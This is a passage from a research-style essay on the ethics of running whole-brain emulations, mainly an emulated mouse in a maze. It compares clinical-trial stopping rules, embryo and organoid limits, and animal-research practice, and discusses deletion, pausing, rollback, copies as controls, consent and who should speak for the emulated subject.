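- how an organoid's complexity compares with that of animals known to have particular capacities
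- specific signs, such as sustained rhythmic activity, responses to stimuli, or evidence that the tissue represents its own internal state
- combinations of size, complexity and function that should trigger a mandatory ethics review

The last suggestion comes closest to a stopping boundary, but nobody has quantified it. The conference leaves that to a parallel academic discussion to avoid delaying guidance on more immediate questions. It also leaves open whether a new or existing organisation should run the system, who would pay, and to whom it would answer. Most of the working groups preferred advice over binding rules. Some suggested that journals could require proof of ethics review and that funders could make compliance a condition of grants.

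Holding off on legislation seems reasonable while organoids are this simple, and patient advocates at Asilomar had a fair point when they asked for oversight that wouldn't slow the search for treatments. Leaving the thresholds undefined is riskier. If the records one day show organoids with sustained rhythms and responses to stimuli, the field will have to see the results first and then decide whether they go too far, when many laboratories depend on the answer. The FEAST trial's monitoring committee faced a similar problem when deaths were reported, because it had no agreed limit for harm.

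The usual reason for waiting to set a threshold is that any threshold chosen today would probably be wrong. This is a good argument against a threshold that ends an experiment, but a much weaker one against a threshold that only calls for a review, because a bad choice then leads to an unnecessary meeting, and the reviewers can propose a better threshold.

Organoid researchers publish coordinated electrical firing as a sign of success, whereas the BrainEx team would have immediately anaesthetised a pig brain that showed any global electrical activity. The measurements aren't equivalent, since the BrainEx recordings covered most of the brain's upper surface and organoid recordings cover a few millimetres of tissue. Treating the two differently is also reasonable, because the pig's brain had presumably supported awareness a few hours earlier and no organoid is known to have done so. An emulation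 of an adult mouse is closer to the pig's brain, both under Sandberg's principle and because it copies a brain that scientists already have reason to think could suffer.

### How these limits differ from a stopping boundary

The table sets the limits in the three fields beside the boundary in a typical drug trial.

| Field | Limit | Who set it | Who can enforce it | Has it been tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
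| Drug trial | Z or another statistic crosses a planned value | Sponsor and committee, before results | Sponsor, on the committee's advice; regulator | Often |
| BrainEx | Any global electrical activity | The researchers | The researchers | No; the recordings stayed flat |
| Human embryos in the UK | 14 days or the primitive streak | Parliament | HFEA and the courts | Yes; a Cambridge team stopped just short of it in 2016 |
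| Organoids in a dish | None | – | – | – |

Statisticians can calculate how often a stopping boundary would halt a harmless trial, and they can check their assumptions against past trials because deaths and heart attacks can be counted. No comparable error rate exists for the limits on pig brain and embryo experiments. Nobody knows how often a flat recording from the brain's surface would miss awareness deeper in the brain, and no later finding is likely to settle whether a particular subject suffered.

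The stopping rule for the mouse run falls between the two. Its false-stop rate can be calculated, but how often it would miss suffering is as uncertain as it was for the pig brains.

More important for emulation, the embryo limit and the BrainEx plan are both meant to keep the experiment away from the point where awareness might begin. People running a drug trial instead accept that participants can suffer and decide how much harm is too much. The mouse run has to take the drug trial's approach because the maze requires a working mouse brain, but its subject is much more like an embryo or a revived pig brain. None of the three fields has used that approach with such a subject, so none offers a precedent for where a committee should set the marker's limit.

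These precedents are more useful for deciding which emulations need a committee and how far each permission should extend. The triggers that Asilomar left unspecified would be easier to define for emulations, because the laboratory knows exactly what it has built. Zanichelli and colleagues list plasticity and neuromodulation among the features of a faithful emulation. A funder could add a body that senses injury and a drive such as hunger, and require an outside review of any model with at least two of these four features. A threshold of two would be as arbitrary as Warnock's 14-day limit for embryos, and as easy to check. Under this rule, an emulated mouse that learned a maze would need a review, while Eon's fly probably would not.

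The HFEA's licences could be a model for limiting emulation experiments after approval. Under the Nuffield Council's proposal, each embryo project would have its own enforceable time limit, and an emulation permit could likewise set a maximum number of simulated hours. This maximum should apply to all copies combined, because otherwise a laboratory with permission for a 30-day mouse run could run a thousand copies for 30 days each. A permit for 720 simulated hours in total would cover one mouse for 30 days or 30 copies for a day each, and the laboratory would need further permission to run more.

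Stopping an experiment means something different in each field. The BrainEx team would have anaesthetised the brain, and the embryo researchers destroyed their embryos. An emulation laboratory could pause its emulated mouse and keep it, at least for a while.

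## When stopping the experiment also stops the subject

When a drug trial ends early, the participants stop taking the drug and get on with their lives. When the mouse run ends, the mouse has nowhere to go, whether distress crossed the limit on day 2 or the run finished on schedule on day 30. Of all the differences between a clinical trial and an emulation experiment, this is probably the most serious. The argument behind it is short:

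1. Stopping a trial protects the participants because they return to a life outside it.
2. An emulation has no life outside its run.
3. So stopping a run does not protect an emulation in the same way.

Both premises are roughly true, but they have exceptions, and the exceptions suggest what a committee could do for the mouse.

### Patients and laboratory animals

Stopping a trial can leave some patients worse off, because a drug that harms most participants may help a few, who then lose it. This may have happened with the heart drug milrinone when the PROMISE trial ended. Still, such patients can go on with their lives, and they can usually get some other treatment.

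Laboratory animals are a bigger exception. As Franco and Olsson (2016) explain in *Killing animals as a necessary evil?*, researchers typically kill them when the experiment ends. They sometimes kill an animal sooner, when it reaches a *humane endpoint*, a level of pain or illness that they set in advance. A mouse with a growing tumour dies at its endpoint, but the rule spares it the last stage of the disease.

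So stopping can protect a subject that has no life to go back to. If the emulated mouse is in severe pain, ending the pain may matter more than anything else. But the usual argument for a humane endpoint is that nobody can relieve the animal's suffering in any other way, and this will less often be true of an emulation. A laboratory with a checkpoint from last Tuesday can return the emulated mouse to the condition it was in then, which a vet can't do for a mouse with advanced cancer.

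### At the mercy of its makers

An emulation has no life outside its run unless its makers give it one. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis: you are vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, only they can provide it, and they are free to withhold it. An emulation needs computing time, a simulated body and a simulated world, and its makers control all three. Chomanski compares its position to a small child's, except that the emulation may never grow out of it.

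An emulation is less vulnerable in this sense when more people can supply what it needs, or when those in control have less freedom to refuse it. If a university computing centre had already agreed to run the mouse in a quiet simulated cage after the experiment, the mouse would have a life outside the maze, and the second premise would be false. The sponsor can make such an arrangement but would have to pay for it.

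Chomanski doesn't think that creating something so dependent is always wrong. In one of his thought experiments, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a person for a man called Balthasar, who will hold a device that can alter that person's mind or kill them. Accepting is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world reliably acts justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski treats the problem more as one of designing good institutions than of personal ethics.

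### Why death might be bad for a mouse

The mouse's loss of any later life matters only if that loss is bad for the mouse. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death harms nobody, because while we exist death hasn't come, and once it comes we no longer exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this perhaps the most influential case against the idea that death can harm the one who dies. If Epicurus was right, a painless deletion does not harm the mouse.

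Philosophers who disagree with him give different reasons. The most common, according to *Death's Shadow Lightened* (Rubio 2021), is *deprivationism*, the view that death is bad because we miss out on the good things we would otherwise have had. On another view, death is less bad for a subject whose memories, habits and intentions would have connected it only weakly to its own future. On a third view, death is bad because it frustrates what the subject wanted, such as to finish a book or see a child grow up.

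People who work with laboratory mice disagree about this too. Franco and Olsson asked 235 people on laboratory animal courses in Portugal to imagine a painful experiment that does no permanent damage and works equally well with twenty mice or with one mouse used repeatedly. Using twenty would spread the pain across more animals, but all of them would probably die afterwards. Of the respondents, 51% chose twenty mice and 49% chose one. Franco and Olsson interpret this as a split between those who put avoiding suffering first and those who put avoiding killing first. A committee for the mouse run might well divide the same way.

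### What a laboratory can do besides switching off

The options for an emulation go well beyond running and not running. The table lists six options and what the subject loses on each view.

| Option | Future good | Psychological connection | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Nothing if the run resumes, everything if it never does | Intact in the saved state | On hold; a human's may go out of date |
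| Slow the run | Nothing, if the subject gets the same simulated time in the end | Intact | A mouse's are unaffected; a human may lose touch with people outside |
| Relieve distress within the run | Nothing, and the future probably improves | Intact, unless the edit changes memory or temperament | Mostly satisfied, since the subject wants the distress to end |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Any good that came of the discarded period | Lost for the discarded period | Those formed since the checkpoint disappear |
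| Transfer to a benign environment | Nothing, and the future probably improves | Intact | Depends on whether the subject wants to be there |
| Delete | Everything it would otherwise have had | Lost completely | Permanently frustrated |

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that a computation produces the same experience however fast it runs. If so, slowing the mouse from ten times natural speed to natural speed doesn't in itself reduce the hours of distress it experiences, but it gives the people watching more time to respond. If the committee needs four real hours to meet, the mouse lives through four simulated hours instead of forty. A pause reduces that to none, so slowing is mainly useful when the vet isn't sure what is wrong and wants to watch the mouse for longer before deciding.

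Pain relief during the run could be very effective. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg suggests that virtual painkillers might work much better than real ones, because the software could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This wouldn't help with fear or boredom, and such an edit can remove the marker of distress without easing the distress itself. It might also ruin the maze data, which would give the laboratory a reason to shut the run down even though the mouse might be better off continuing in comfort with no scientific value.

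Giving the mouse a benign environment, such as a cage with nesting material and no maze, is the closest thing to sending a patient home. Moving it to another computer needn't count as a loss, since Bostrom and Shulman think that such a move can preserve what matters in survival. The environment might not turn out to be benign, though. Franco and Olsson warn that retired laboratory animals can have physical and behavioural problems, from long captivity or from failing to adapt to their new homes. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested at a 2013 conference that virtual worlds might be too dull for the minds living in them. The laboratory should therefore keep taking the hourly distress readings after the transfer.

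### Partial death

Returning to an earlier checkpoint has no real counterpart in medicine. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and it irreversibly ends experience and identity. Emulations, he adds, "can have partial deaths that do not seem as bad". An emulation that risked its life and was destroyed might come back from a backup without its memories since the last save.

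*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, takes this idea further. He imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who pays for a backup every year and then dies in a parachuting accident. A week later, a new Shriya is restored from a backup five months old. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course. She would have lost far more if the backup had been ten years old, and if it had been made when she was five, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel concludes that death would be a matter of degree for such beings.

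By this measure, restoring the mouse from day 12 to day 10 is a very small death, because the mouse loses two days and whatever it learned about the maze in that time. If those days were miserable, forgetting them may even be good for it.

But the distress still happened, and what follows the rollback matters more than the rollback itself. In Bradley and Saad's paper, the company OpenMind often rolls back Emma, an emulated human, because she works best in certain states. For bureaucratic tasks, the ideal Emma believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. The rollbacks also save the company from running her while she sleeps or declines. Similarly, a laboratory that reloads the mouse from day 10 and sends it back into the same maze will probably cause the same distress again. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it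 once. A rollback therefore protects the mouse only if the protocol also changes.

### Deletion and the case of Emma

Deletion is the option most like a humane endpoint. In *The Euthanasia of Companion Animals*, Cholbi (2017) argues that a comparative account of death, which compares dying now with the life the animal would otherwise have, best explains when killing a pet is justified. On this account, death takes nothing good from a dog that faces only untreatable pain.

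The comparison seems to favour deleting the mouse whenever the alternative is more distress, but the laboratory decides what the alternative is. If it never budgeted for a quiet cage, it can truthfully say that the mouse had nothing good to look forward to. An owner who refused to buy cheap medicine for a dog and then called its death a mercy would make much the same excuse. A committee should compare deletion with the best life the sponsor could reasonably have provided, whether or not the sponsor planned to provide it.

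Bradley and Saad similarly think that OpenMind wrongfully destroys many people while preparing Emma for work. The company creates many copies of her and routinely deletes them, and Bradley and Saad count the copies as distinct persons. OpenMind might plead self-defence, because an emulation with the wrong goals could be dangerous. They reply that many of the copies were too confused to threaten anyone, that killing the capable ones would be like assassinating innocent scientists who might one day misuse what they know, and that OpenMind created the danger itself.

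OpenMind's best defence, they think, is that it has treated the copies so badly that destruction is the lesser misfortune. But OpenMind can't use this defence to justify its conduct as a whole, because doing so means admitting all the other harms. A laboratory that deletes an emulated mouse to end distress caused by its own protocol is in the same position. Deletion may be the best choice left, but the laboratory may still have wronged the mouse.

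Bradley and Saad argue that saving backups of Emma at intervals would at best reduce wrongful destruction by multiplying wrongful creation. That seems doubtful for a backup nobody runs, because a saved file has no experiences and it is hard to see whom its existence could wrong. Their harder question is what ensures that nobody eventually destroys the backups as well.

### Whether a pause is harmless

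A laboratory could reply that it doesn't need a plan for what happens to the mouse when the experiment ends, because it will only pause the mouse, never delete it. On this view the mouse loses nothing, since it feels nothing and doesn't change while paused, and anyone can resume it later. This reply is strong because people lose consciousness under anaesthetic without being harmed by the gap, and a paused brain doesn't even age.

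For a pause of a few days, while the committee decides what to do, the reply seems right. For longer pauses, it depends on somebody resuming the run. Suppose nobody has a duty to do so, and each year there is a 5% chance that the laboratory closes, loses the encryption keys or throws out the drives. After 20 years, the chance that the mouse still exists is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After 50 years, it is about 8%. A mouse that nobody ever resumes misses the same future as a deleted one. The pause preserves a chance of a future, and the value of that chance depends on who is responsible for resuming the run.

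Another problem with the reply is that the checkpoint can preserve distress. If the software pauses the mouse during a bout of distress, the mouse feels nothing until it is restarted, and then the bout resumes. Restarting that state causes more distress unless the laboratory relieves the mouse first. If ten research groups each run the file to see what went wrong, ten mice go through the rest of the same bout. The groups could learn a good deal by examining the saved state as data without running it, and the committee should insist that they do.

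Copies complicate the matter further. Suppose that on day 5 the laboratory copies the mouse, leaves one copy in the maze and puts the other in a quiet cage. If the committee permanently halts the maze copy a minute later, the caged copy lacks only that minute of its experience, and one might say that the mouse lives on. If the committee waits until day 15, the caged copy lacks ten days of the maze copy's experience. Halting the maze copy then resembles a ten-day rollback, if psychological connection is what counts. On the deprivation view, the harm depends on whether the caged mouse's future is also the maze mouse's future, and philosophers have not agreed on an answer.

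BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* asks whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies exist, and whether repeatedly deleting copies would respect its dignity. The existence of another copy makes no difference to suffering, at least, because the comfort of an emulated mouse in a cage doesn't relieve the suffering of its copy in a maze. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about compensation, which is that a generous gift to a stranger doesn't make up for stealing from someone else.

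A pause is harmless when it is short, or when someone has a duty to end it and the means to do so well. If a laboratory uses pauses to avoid hard decisions about its emulated mice, it is in effect deleting them slowly.

### What state to leave the mouse in

A monitoring committee in medicine decides whether to stop a trial. For the mouse run, that is the easy part, because the software can pause the mouse within seconds. The committee must then decide what state to leave the mouse in.

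Suppose the readings cross the limit at hour 35. The laboratory has checkpoints from hour 0 and hour 24, and the vet thinks from the recordings that the distress began around hour 20. Resuming from hour 35 means treating the mouse first and hoping the treatment works. The hour-24 checkpoint is no better, because the mouse was already distressed. The mouse was calm at hour 0, but returning to that checkpoint would erase about a day and a half of its memories, nearly half of them from the distressed hours. For a mouse, returning to hour 0 and moving it to the quiet cage looks like the best choice. The laboratory can keep the hour-35 file encrypted as evidence, with a rule against running it, until the committee authorises its deletion.

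The harm from a false stop also depends on what happens after the pause. Deletion ends the life of a mouse that was doing well. If the mouse is moved to a quiet cage instead, the laboratory loses its maze data but the mouse loses very little.

Storage and retirement both need funding, and storage costs less. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information to reconstruct the most advanced AI systems, and suggest that about 0.1% of the budget for running a system may be a reasonable amount to spend on this. Retiring a mouse for two years, about a laboratory mouse's lifespan, would take 73 days of computing at ten times natural speed, about 24 times as long as the experiment. An emulated mouse might not age, and the committee would then have to decide when its retirement ends.

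One advantage of emulation is that a paused mouse doesn't notice waiting, so a laboratory with ten mice could retire them one after another on the same hardware in about two years. This is a good use of the argument that a pause is harmless, because every mouse has a place in the queue and a date when its pause will end.

Animal research offers some precedents for who should pay for a subject's care after an experiment. Since 2006, Indian rules have made researchers responsible for the dogs, sheep, monkeys and other large animals they use, even after the experiment ends, unless euthanasia is more humane. The research budget must cover the animal's care for its expected lifespan, with more money for more sentient species. The United States forbids killing surplus chimpanzees in the care of federal agencies and set up a fund for their sanctuaries. An emulation sponsor could likewise put money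 for storage and retirement into a separate fund before the run starts.

Under the Indian rules, small laboratory mammals do not need aftercare. One objection is therefore that a laboratory might kill hundreds of living mice a year while paying for one emulated mouse to live out its life in a simulated cage. Sandberg's principle requires only that people treat the emulation as they would treat the original animal, and the original animal would be dead. Among 193 people on the same kind of course in Portugal, 92% thought researchers should consider adoption or a sanctuary for dogs where possible, but only 42% thought so for rats.

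Two years of retirement would be generous by current standards, but that doesn't make immediate deletion right, because some of the usual reasons for killing living mice don't apply to emulated ones. Researchers often need a living mouse's tissue, and keeping the mouse alive requires a cage and someone to clean it. An emulated mouse's tissue is already stored as data, and its cage needs no cleaning. A fair minimum would be to keep a checkpoint from when the mouse was calm, then run the mouse in the quiet virtual cage long enough to confirm that the distress has gone before deciding about deletion. If the committee later approves a painless deletion, the mouse will lose some pleasant days it didn't know it could have, but probably no plans.

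### If the subject is human

Almost none of this leniency applies to a human emulation. Franco and Olsson note that death may be worse for someone who knows it is coming, because they can also suffer from worrying about it. A human emulation would have plans, attachments and probably strong views about its own deletion. It might also have more to lose than a biological person. Bradley and Saad point out that if Emma's digital medium allowed her to live indefinitely, death would deprive her of much more than it does a typical human.

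Even the milder options harm a human more than a mouse. A person who resumes after 40 years may find that everyone they knew has died, while a mouse finds the same cage and bedding. Slowing a human emulation to a tenth of natural speed makes conversation with people outside nearly impossible, and Sandberg has asked whether emulated people should have a right to run in real time. A rollback of a day and a half matters little to the mouse, but it could erase a person's reconciliation with someone or a decision they had struggled over for years.

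The first human emulations are the most likely to need long-term care. Sandberg thinks early scans may be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". He argues that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological human in the same condition, it is wrong to do it to the emulation. BioEdge quotes him as saying this could leave society with many emulated "patients" who use significant resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

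Sandberg is unsure whether researchers may store such an emulation while they try to make a better version. Storage is easier to defend if the aim is to treat the same person later, as a surgeon might keep a patient unconscious until an operation is possible. But a better version made from a new scan would be a different person, and making it would not help the person in storage.

A sponsor of the mouse run can meet its obligations with a fund that covers a few months of computing. For a human emulation, the sponsor would have to guarantee lifelong care, possibly for a life with no fixed length, through an institution likely to outlast the laboratory. This may be affordable, because Bradley and Saad expect emulations to need far less computing power to run than to develop. A sponsor that can't provide this guarantee should not start the run, because its committee would have no acceptable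 way to stop it, however strict the stopping rule.

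## No comparison group, no consent and no benefit to the subject

Even with the mouse's retirement paid for, a laboratory can't run its experiment quite like a clinical trial. A trial's monitoring committee can usually compare treated participants with untreated ones. The participants have agreed to take part, may leave, and might benefit from the treatment. The mouse experiment starts with none of these advantages, so its committee would have to find a substitute for each.

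### Where the 2% comes from

People who don't take a drug also have heart attacks, so researchers can't tell whether the drug causes them unless they know how many to expect without it. According to the FDA's draft, researchers can detect a drug's effect on such harms only by comparing treatment and control groups. Some trials have no control group and use data on earlier patients instead.

The stopping rule for the mouse run assumes that the marker of distress appears in 2% of a calm mouse's hours and 10% of a distressed one's. The 2% would have to come from living mice, so the rule works only if a calm emulated mouse shows the marker about as often as a calm living one. A slightly wrong setting in the neurons that produce the marker could raise the rate to 5% without distressing the mouse. The likelihood ratio would then drift as it does with the weak marker described earlier, and a rule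 meant to allow at most 10% false stops would stop more than three-quarters of calm runs before day 30.

Worse, the extra markers may be accurate because being emulated is itself unpleasant. An error in the model might cause something like constant nausea or panic, in the maze or out of it. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company OpenMind builds Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of people, and for a long time her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. They also warn of "alien harms", kinds of suffering that humans can't undergo or even imagine. A marker calibrated on living mice might miss such suffering.

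If the marker appears in 5% of hours while the mouse sits in a quiet cage, it could be harmless or a sign of distress. The engineers will be tempted to assume it is harmless, record 5% as normal for this mouse and adjust the rule to match, which would make any distress part of the baseline.

### Copies as controls

The laboratory can copy the emulated mouse, put one copy in the maze and leave the other in the cage. Drug companies can't copy their patients, so they use random allocation to make the groups in a trial similar on average. The two copies of the mouse start with the same brain, memories and mood, so any later difference between them comes from the maze or from random noise in the software.

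With a copy for comparison, the committee no longer needs to know the 2%. It looks at the hours in which exactly one of the two mice shows the marker. If the maze does no harm, that mouse is equally likely to be either copy. If the maze raises the rate from 2% to 10%, it is the maze copy about 84.5% of the time. Each such hour then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.845/0.5, or 1.69, when the maze copy shows the marker, and by 0.155/0.5, or 0.31, when the caged copy does. These hours make up 11.6% of the total, so the logarithm of the ratio rises in an average hour by

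0.116 × (0.845 × ln 1.69 + 0.155 × ln 0.31) ≈ 0.030.

At that rate, a distressed mouse spends about 76 hours in the maze before the ratio reaches 10, compared with 27 hours when the committee knows the baseline (both figures ignore overshoot). Using ten caged copies instead of one would cut the wait to about 33 hours.

Adding ten emulated mice as controls does no harm if the mice are comfortable, but nobody knows yet whether they are. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, running a painful emulation with ten controls means that eleven mice suffer.

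A caged copy is an almost perfect control for the maze, but it can't show whether the emulation itself causes distress. Suppose the maze copy and the caged copy both show the distress marker in 10% of hours because of the same modelling error. The committee would probably conclude, correctly, that the maze isn't to blame, and the experiment could continue for 30 days, with 1,440 hours of distress between the two mice.

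Living mice don't share the emulation's errors, so they can help to expose them. But they differ from the emulation in many other ways, so an excess of markers could have many explanations. It seems best to use living mice first and copies later. The laboratory would start with one emulated mouse in the quiet cage, using the 10% rule and the living mice's baseline. If the mouse is distressed, the rule should stop the run after a day or two. If it is calm and the 2% figure is right, the ratio falls to a tenth after about 45 simulated hours on average, or four and a half real hours. The laboratory would copy the mouse and open the maze only after the ratio had fallen that far.

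If the marker appears too often in the cage, the committee should presume distress until the engineers find a harmless cause. The search could delay the first laboratory by months. Later laboratories with the same emulation could use the first laboratory's quiet-cage runs as historical controls.

### Research on people who can't be asked

Chomanski observes that airline passengers entrust their lives to other people, and that this is acceptable partly because they chose to fly. Participants in an ordinary trial also choose their risks. But an emulation cannot accept or refuse its own creation, so its makers impose its vulnerability on it.

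US regulators have faced a similar problem. When investigators compare two treatments for people whose hearts have stopped, the patients are unconscious, must be treated within minutes, and can't be identified in advance. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement for such cases, the only ones in which the agency's regulations require an independent monitoring committee.

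The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets the conditions. An ethics review board can approve a trial only if the board and a doctor who is not otherwise involved in the trial agree that, among other things:

- the patients' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory
- nobody can obtain consent in time
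- taking part might benefit the patients directly, and earlier studies, including animal studies, support this
- the trial could not practicably go ahead if it required consent

The investigators must also try to reach each patient's legal representative or, failing that, a relative, who may object. Before the trial, the investigators or the board must consult the communities the patients will come from, which must also receive public notice of the plans and risks. Patients who recover must be told what happened and may leave the trial. If a board refuses to approve the trial, the sponsor must tell the FDA and any other board considering the same trial or one much like it, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient board.

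FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors* explains that the extra protections exist because these patients can neither consent nor "actively refuse enrollment". The emulated mouse can't do either, so the emergency rule is a better starting point than the ordinary trial. The rule also doesn't rely on a committee alone to make up for missing consent. An emulation laboratory could adopt most of its protections, including the public plan and the duty to report refusals. The shared committee proposed earlier would fit too, since FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) lets sponsors use an existing one. Consultation would be harder because the mouse has no community, though animal welfare groups and pain scientists might stand in for one.

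Strictly applied, however, the rule would forbid the mouse run, which doesn't meet its conditions. The mouse has no life-threatening illness, and the maze offers it no treatment. The researchers didn't cause the patients' emergency, whereas the laboratory creates both the mouse and the problem of consent. The rule might allow an experimental repair to an existing emulation with a severe defect. For anything else, a laboratory can adopt the rule's protections but can't cite the rule as permission.

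### What a human emulation's yes and no are worth

Before creating a human emulation, researchers can at least ask the person whose brain they will scan. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) recommends volunteers between 21 and 65 who give informed consent. A training period would give them time to understand what they are agreeing to and, ideally, lead those with doubts to withdraw before the procedure. Staff and their relatives couldn't volunteer, because they might feel pressured to take part. The Human Genome Project barred laboratory staff from donating DNA out of the same concern. Feygin and colleagues also worry that donors may regret the decision too late, when ethics rules may forbid switching the emulation off.

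They also suggest that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research on people, arguably covers research on the emulation, because the emulation is identifiable human data. This protection would be odd, because it would treat the emulation as information about the donor and give the rights to the donor.

An emulation's refusal to take part overrides the consent form that the donor signed. The emulation will remember signing the form, which complicates the question of whether the donor's consent binds it, but a committee doesn't have to decide whether the two are the same person. If they are different people, the donor's signature can't commit the emulation to anything, and if they are the same person, the emulation has the same right as any participant to change its mind.

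An emulation's agreement deserves less weight. Bradley and Saad point out that an emulation can't consent in advance to the process that shapes its willingness to consent. If researchers deceive it during testing, its consent isn't informed, and if they then alter its mind drastically, its earlier agreement may no longer be valid. They also compare the emulation to someone who offers a kidney to a stranger. Doctors need stronger evidence of consent for that donation than for a routine treatment that helps the patient.

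Sun Probe, a thought experiment by Schwitzgebel and Garza that Bradley and Saad discuss, is an extreme case of engineered consent. It is a conscious spacecraft designed to want to plunge into the Sun and to believe that it chose the mission freely. Its enthusiasm shows only that its designers succeeded. Bostrom and Shulman treat consent as necessary before anyone puts a capable AI to work, but not as reliably sufficient, particularly when the consent has been engineered. They also advise against creating minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

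Researchers can also get consent more crudely, by reloading a checkpoint and asking again until the emulation agrees. Suppose an emulated woman agrees to a painful test 30% of the time, depending on her mood and on how the researchers phrase the question. If they reload the same checkpoint and ask ten times, they have a 97% chance of getting at least one yes. Someone from outside the laboratory should therefore ask for consent, the log should record every answer, and a single refusal should rule out the test.

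A run should pause at once if the subject pleads to stop, but her plea to continue should never be enough to keep it going. The laboratory benefits from a willing subject, so its edits are more likely to create false willingness than false reluctance. A plea to stop can still be false, since a software fault could make an emulation repeat "stop" endlessly, but a short pause does little harm and lets the committee find out what the plea meant. She may want to leave the test and go on living. If she begs to continue, she may only be afraid of deletion. Researchers should therefore offer leaving the experiment and being switched off as separate choices, because a subject isn't free to leave if she expects to lose her life by leaving.

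The mouse can't ask to stop, but the laboratory could give it a door from the maze to the quiet cage that it can use whenever it likes. Investigators will object that the door will spoil some of the data, which it probably will, and that a mouse may leave because it wants to sleep. But how readily the mouse goes back into the maze is also evidence of how it feels, and this evidence doesn't depend on the marker. The door is useful only if nobody has altered the mouse's wish to use it, so the committee should have to approve any edit that makes the mouse keener to explore.

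### What the subject stands to gain

Doctors can assign patients to treatments at random because experts don't know which treatment is better. This uncertainty is called *equipoise*, and it means that nobody who joins a trial gives up a treatment that experts know to be superior. Equipoise may end as results come in, and the monitoring committee is usually the first to notice. A stopping boundary is partly a judgment about when equipoise has ended.

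Another test, besides equipoise, comes from the FDA's regulations, which require the risks to participants to be reasonable in relation to the benefits to them, "if any", and to the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. The words "if any" allow for studies like the one in Rennes, whose healthy volunteers had no illness for the drug to treat. Those volunteers could consent, whereas emergency patients can't but might benefit.

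| Research | Can the subject consent? | Might the subject benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drug trial | Yes | Yes |
| Drug test on healthy volunteers | Yes | Not medically |
| Emergency research | No | Yes |
| Experiment on a living mouse | No | Usually not |
| The mouse run | No | Usually not |

Rules for research on people seldom allow both answers to be no unless the risk is small. Animal research routinely allows it.

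The maze experiment lacks equipoise even before the first reading. Equipoise is uncertainty about which treatment is better, and the mouse has no condition to treat. A bored mouse might enjoy the maze, but then researchers could leave the door open and let it enter by choice.

The mouse owes its whole life to the experiment, but this is a weak defence of harming it. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence of OpenMind, that the harms to Emma are justified if her life is good on balance. They quote Schwitzgebel's answer that helping a colleague get a large pay rise doesn't justify stealing $1,000 from her. The defence is even weaker for the mouse, because the laboratory could create the mouse without putting it through the maze.

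Animal research uses a different test. British licensing weighs harm against benefit, as Bostrom notes, and the benefits can go entirely to others. This test fits the mouse run better than equipoise does. It also gives the committee a further reason to stop, because only knowledge can justify the mouse's distress, and at some point the run stops producing it. If the mouse has mastered the maze by day 12, the remaining 18 days may add almost nothing, and even mild distress is then hard to justify. The same is true if it is clear that the mouse will never learn. The committee therefore needs to see the maze scores as well as the distress readings.

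A better argument for emulation is that it may spare living animals. Live Science mentions the suggestion that virtual laboratory animals could replace real ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an emulated mouse can suffer as a living one does. Replacing twenty living mice with twenty emulated ones then cuts the expected number of mice able to suffer from 20 to 4. A committee that blocked the replacement out of caution could do more harm than good.

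The gain depends on laboratories limiting the number of emulations, though, because copies are easy to make. A laboratory that runs 200 emulated mice where it once used twenty living ones raises the expected number to 40. The first emulations are also unlikely to replace any animals, since researchers need living mice to build the model and to measure the marker's baseline. Defenders can fairly argue that this early work will spare animals later, but somebody should check that it does. The committee could ask the sponsor to name the animal experiment that a run will replace, and later confirm that nobody carried it out.

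Using an emulated mouse in place of a living one doesn't excuse every harm to the emulation. Bostrom and Shulman accept that some limited harms to digital minds might be justified where similar harms to animals would be. They add that fewer such exceptions may be justified for digital minds, because it may be easier to build one that serves the same purpose without suffering.

### Someone to speak for the mouse

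Gizmodo quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that the first conscious machines would have "no representatives in any ethics committee". The emergency rule gives an unconscious patient a representative or a relative who can object, so one remedy would be to reserve a seat on the mouse run's committee for a representative of the mouse. The other members have to balance the mouse's welfare against the research, but its representative wouldn't, and would be the person most likely to ask what purpose day 13 serves.

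Giving the mouse's representative a seat on the committee has several drawbacks. The FDA advises against members with strong views, and a representative would have them by design. The other four members might leave the mouse's welfare to the representative and then outvote them. No one knows what the mouse would want, so one representative might ask for a painless deletion and another for two years in the quiet cage, depending on whether they think death harms a mouse. If the run uses copies, their interests may also differ.

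Chomanski argues more generally that the people who protect emulations will be as self-interested and ignorant as the people who create them. Interest groups might capture a licensing system, and there is little solid evidence that ethics boards would protect emulations effectively. Chomanski suggests having agencies compete to protect human emulations. An emulation that earned money could pay one agency for protection and switch to another if the first did badly.

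Because an emulated animal can't hire anyone to represent it, Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse but also, as Chomanski acknowledges, to hope for it. A lawsuit would also come long after a three-day run was over. The liability insurance that laboratories would then want may be the more useful part of the proposal, because an insurer could insist on an inspection before the run starts.

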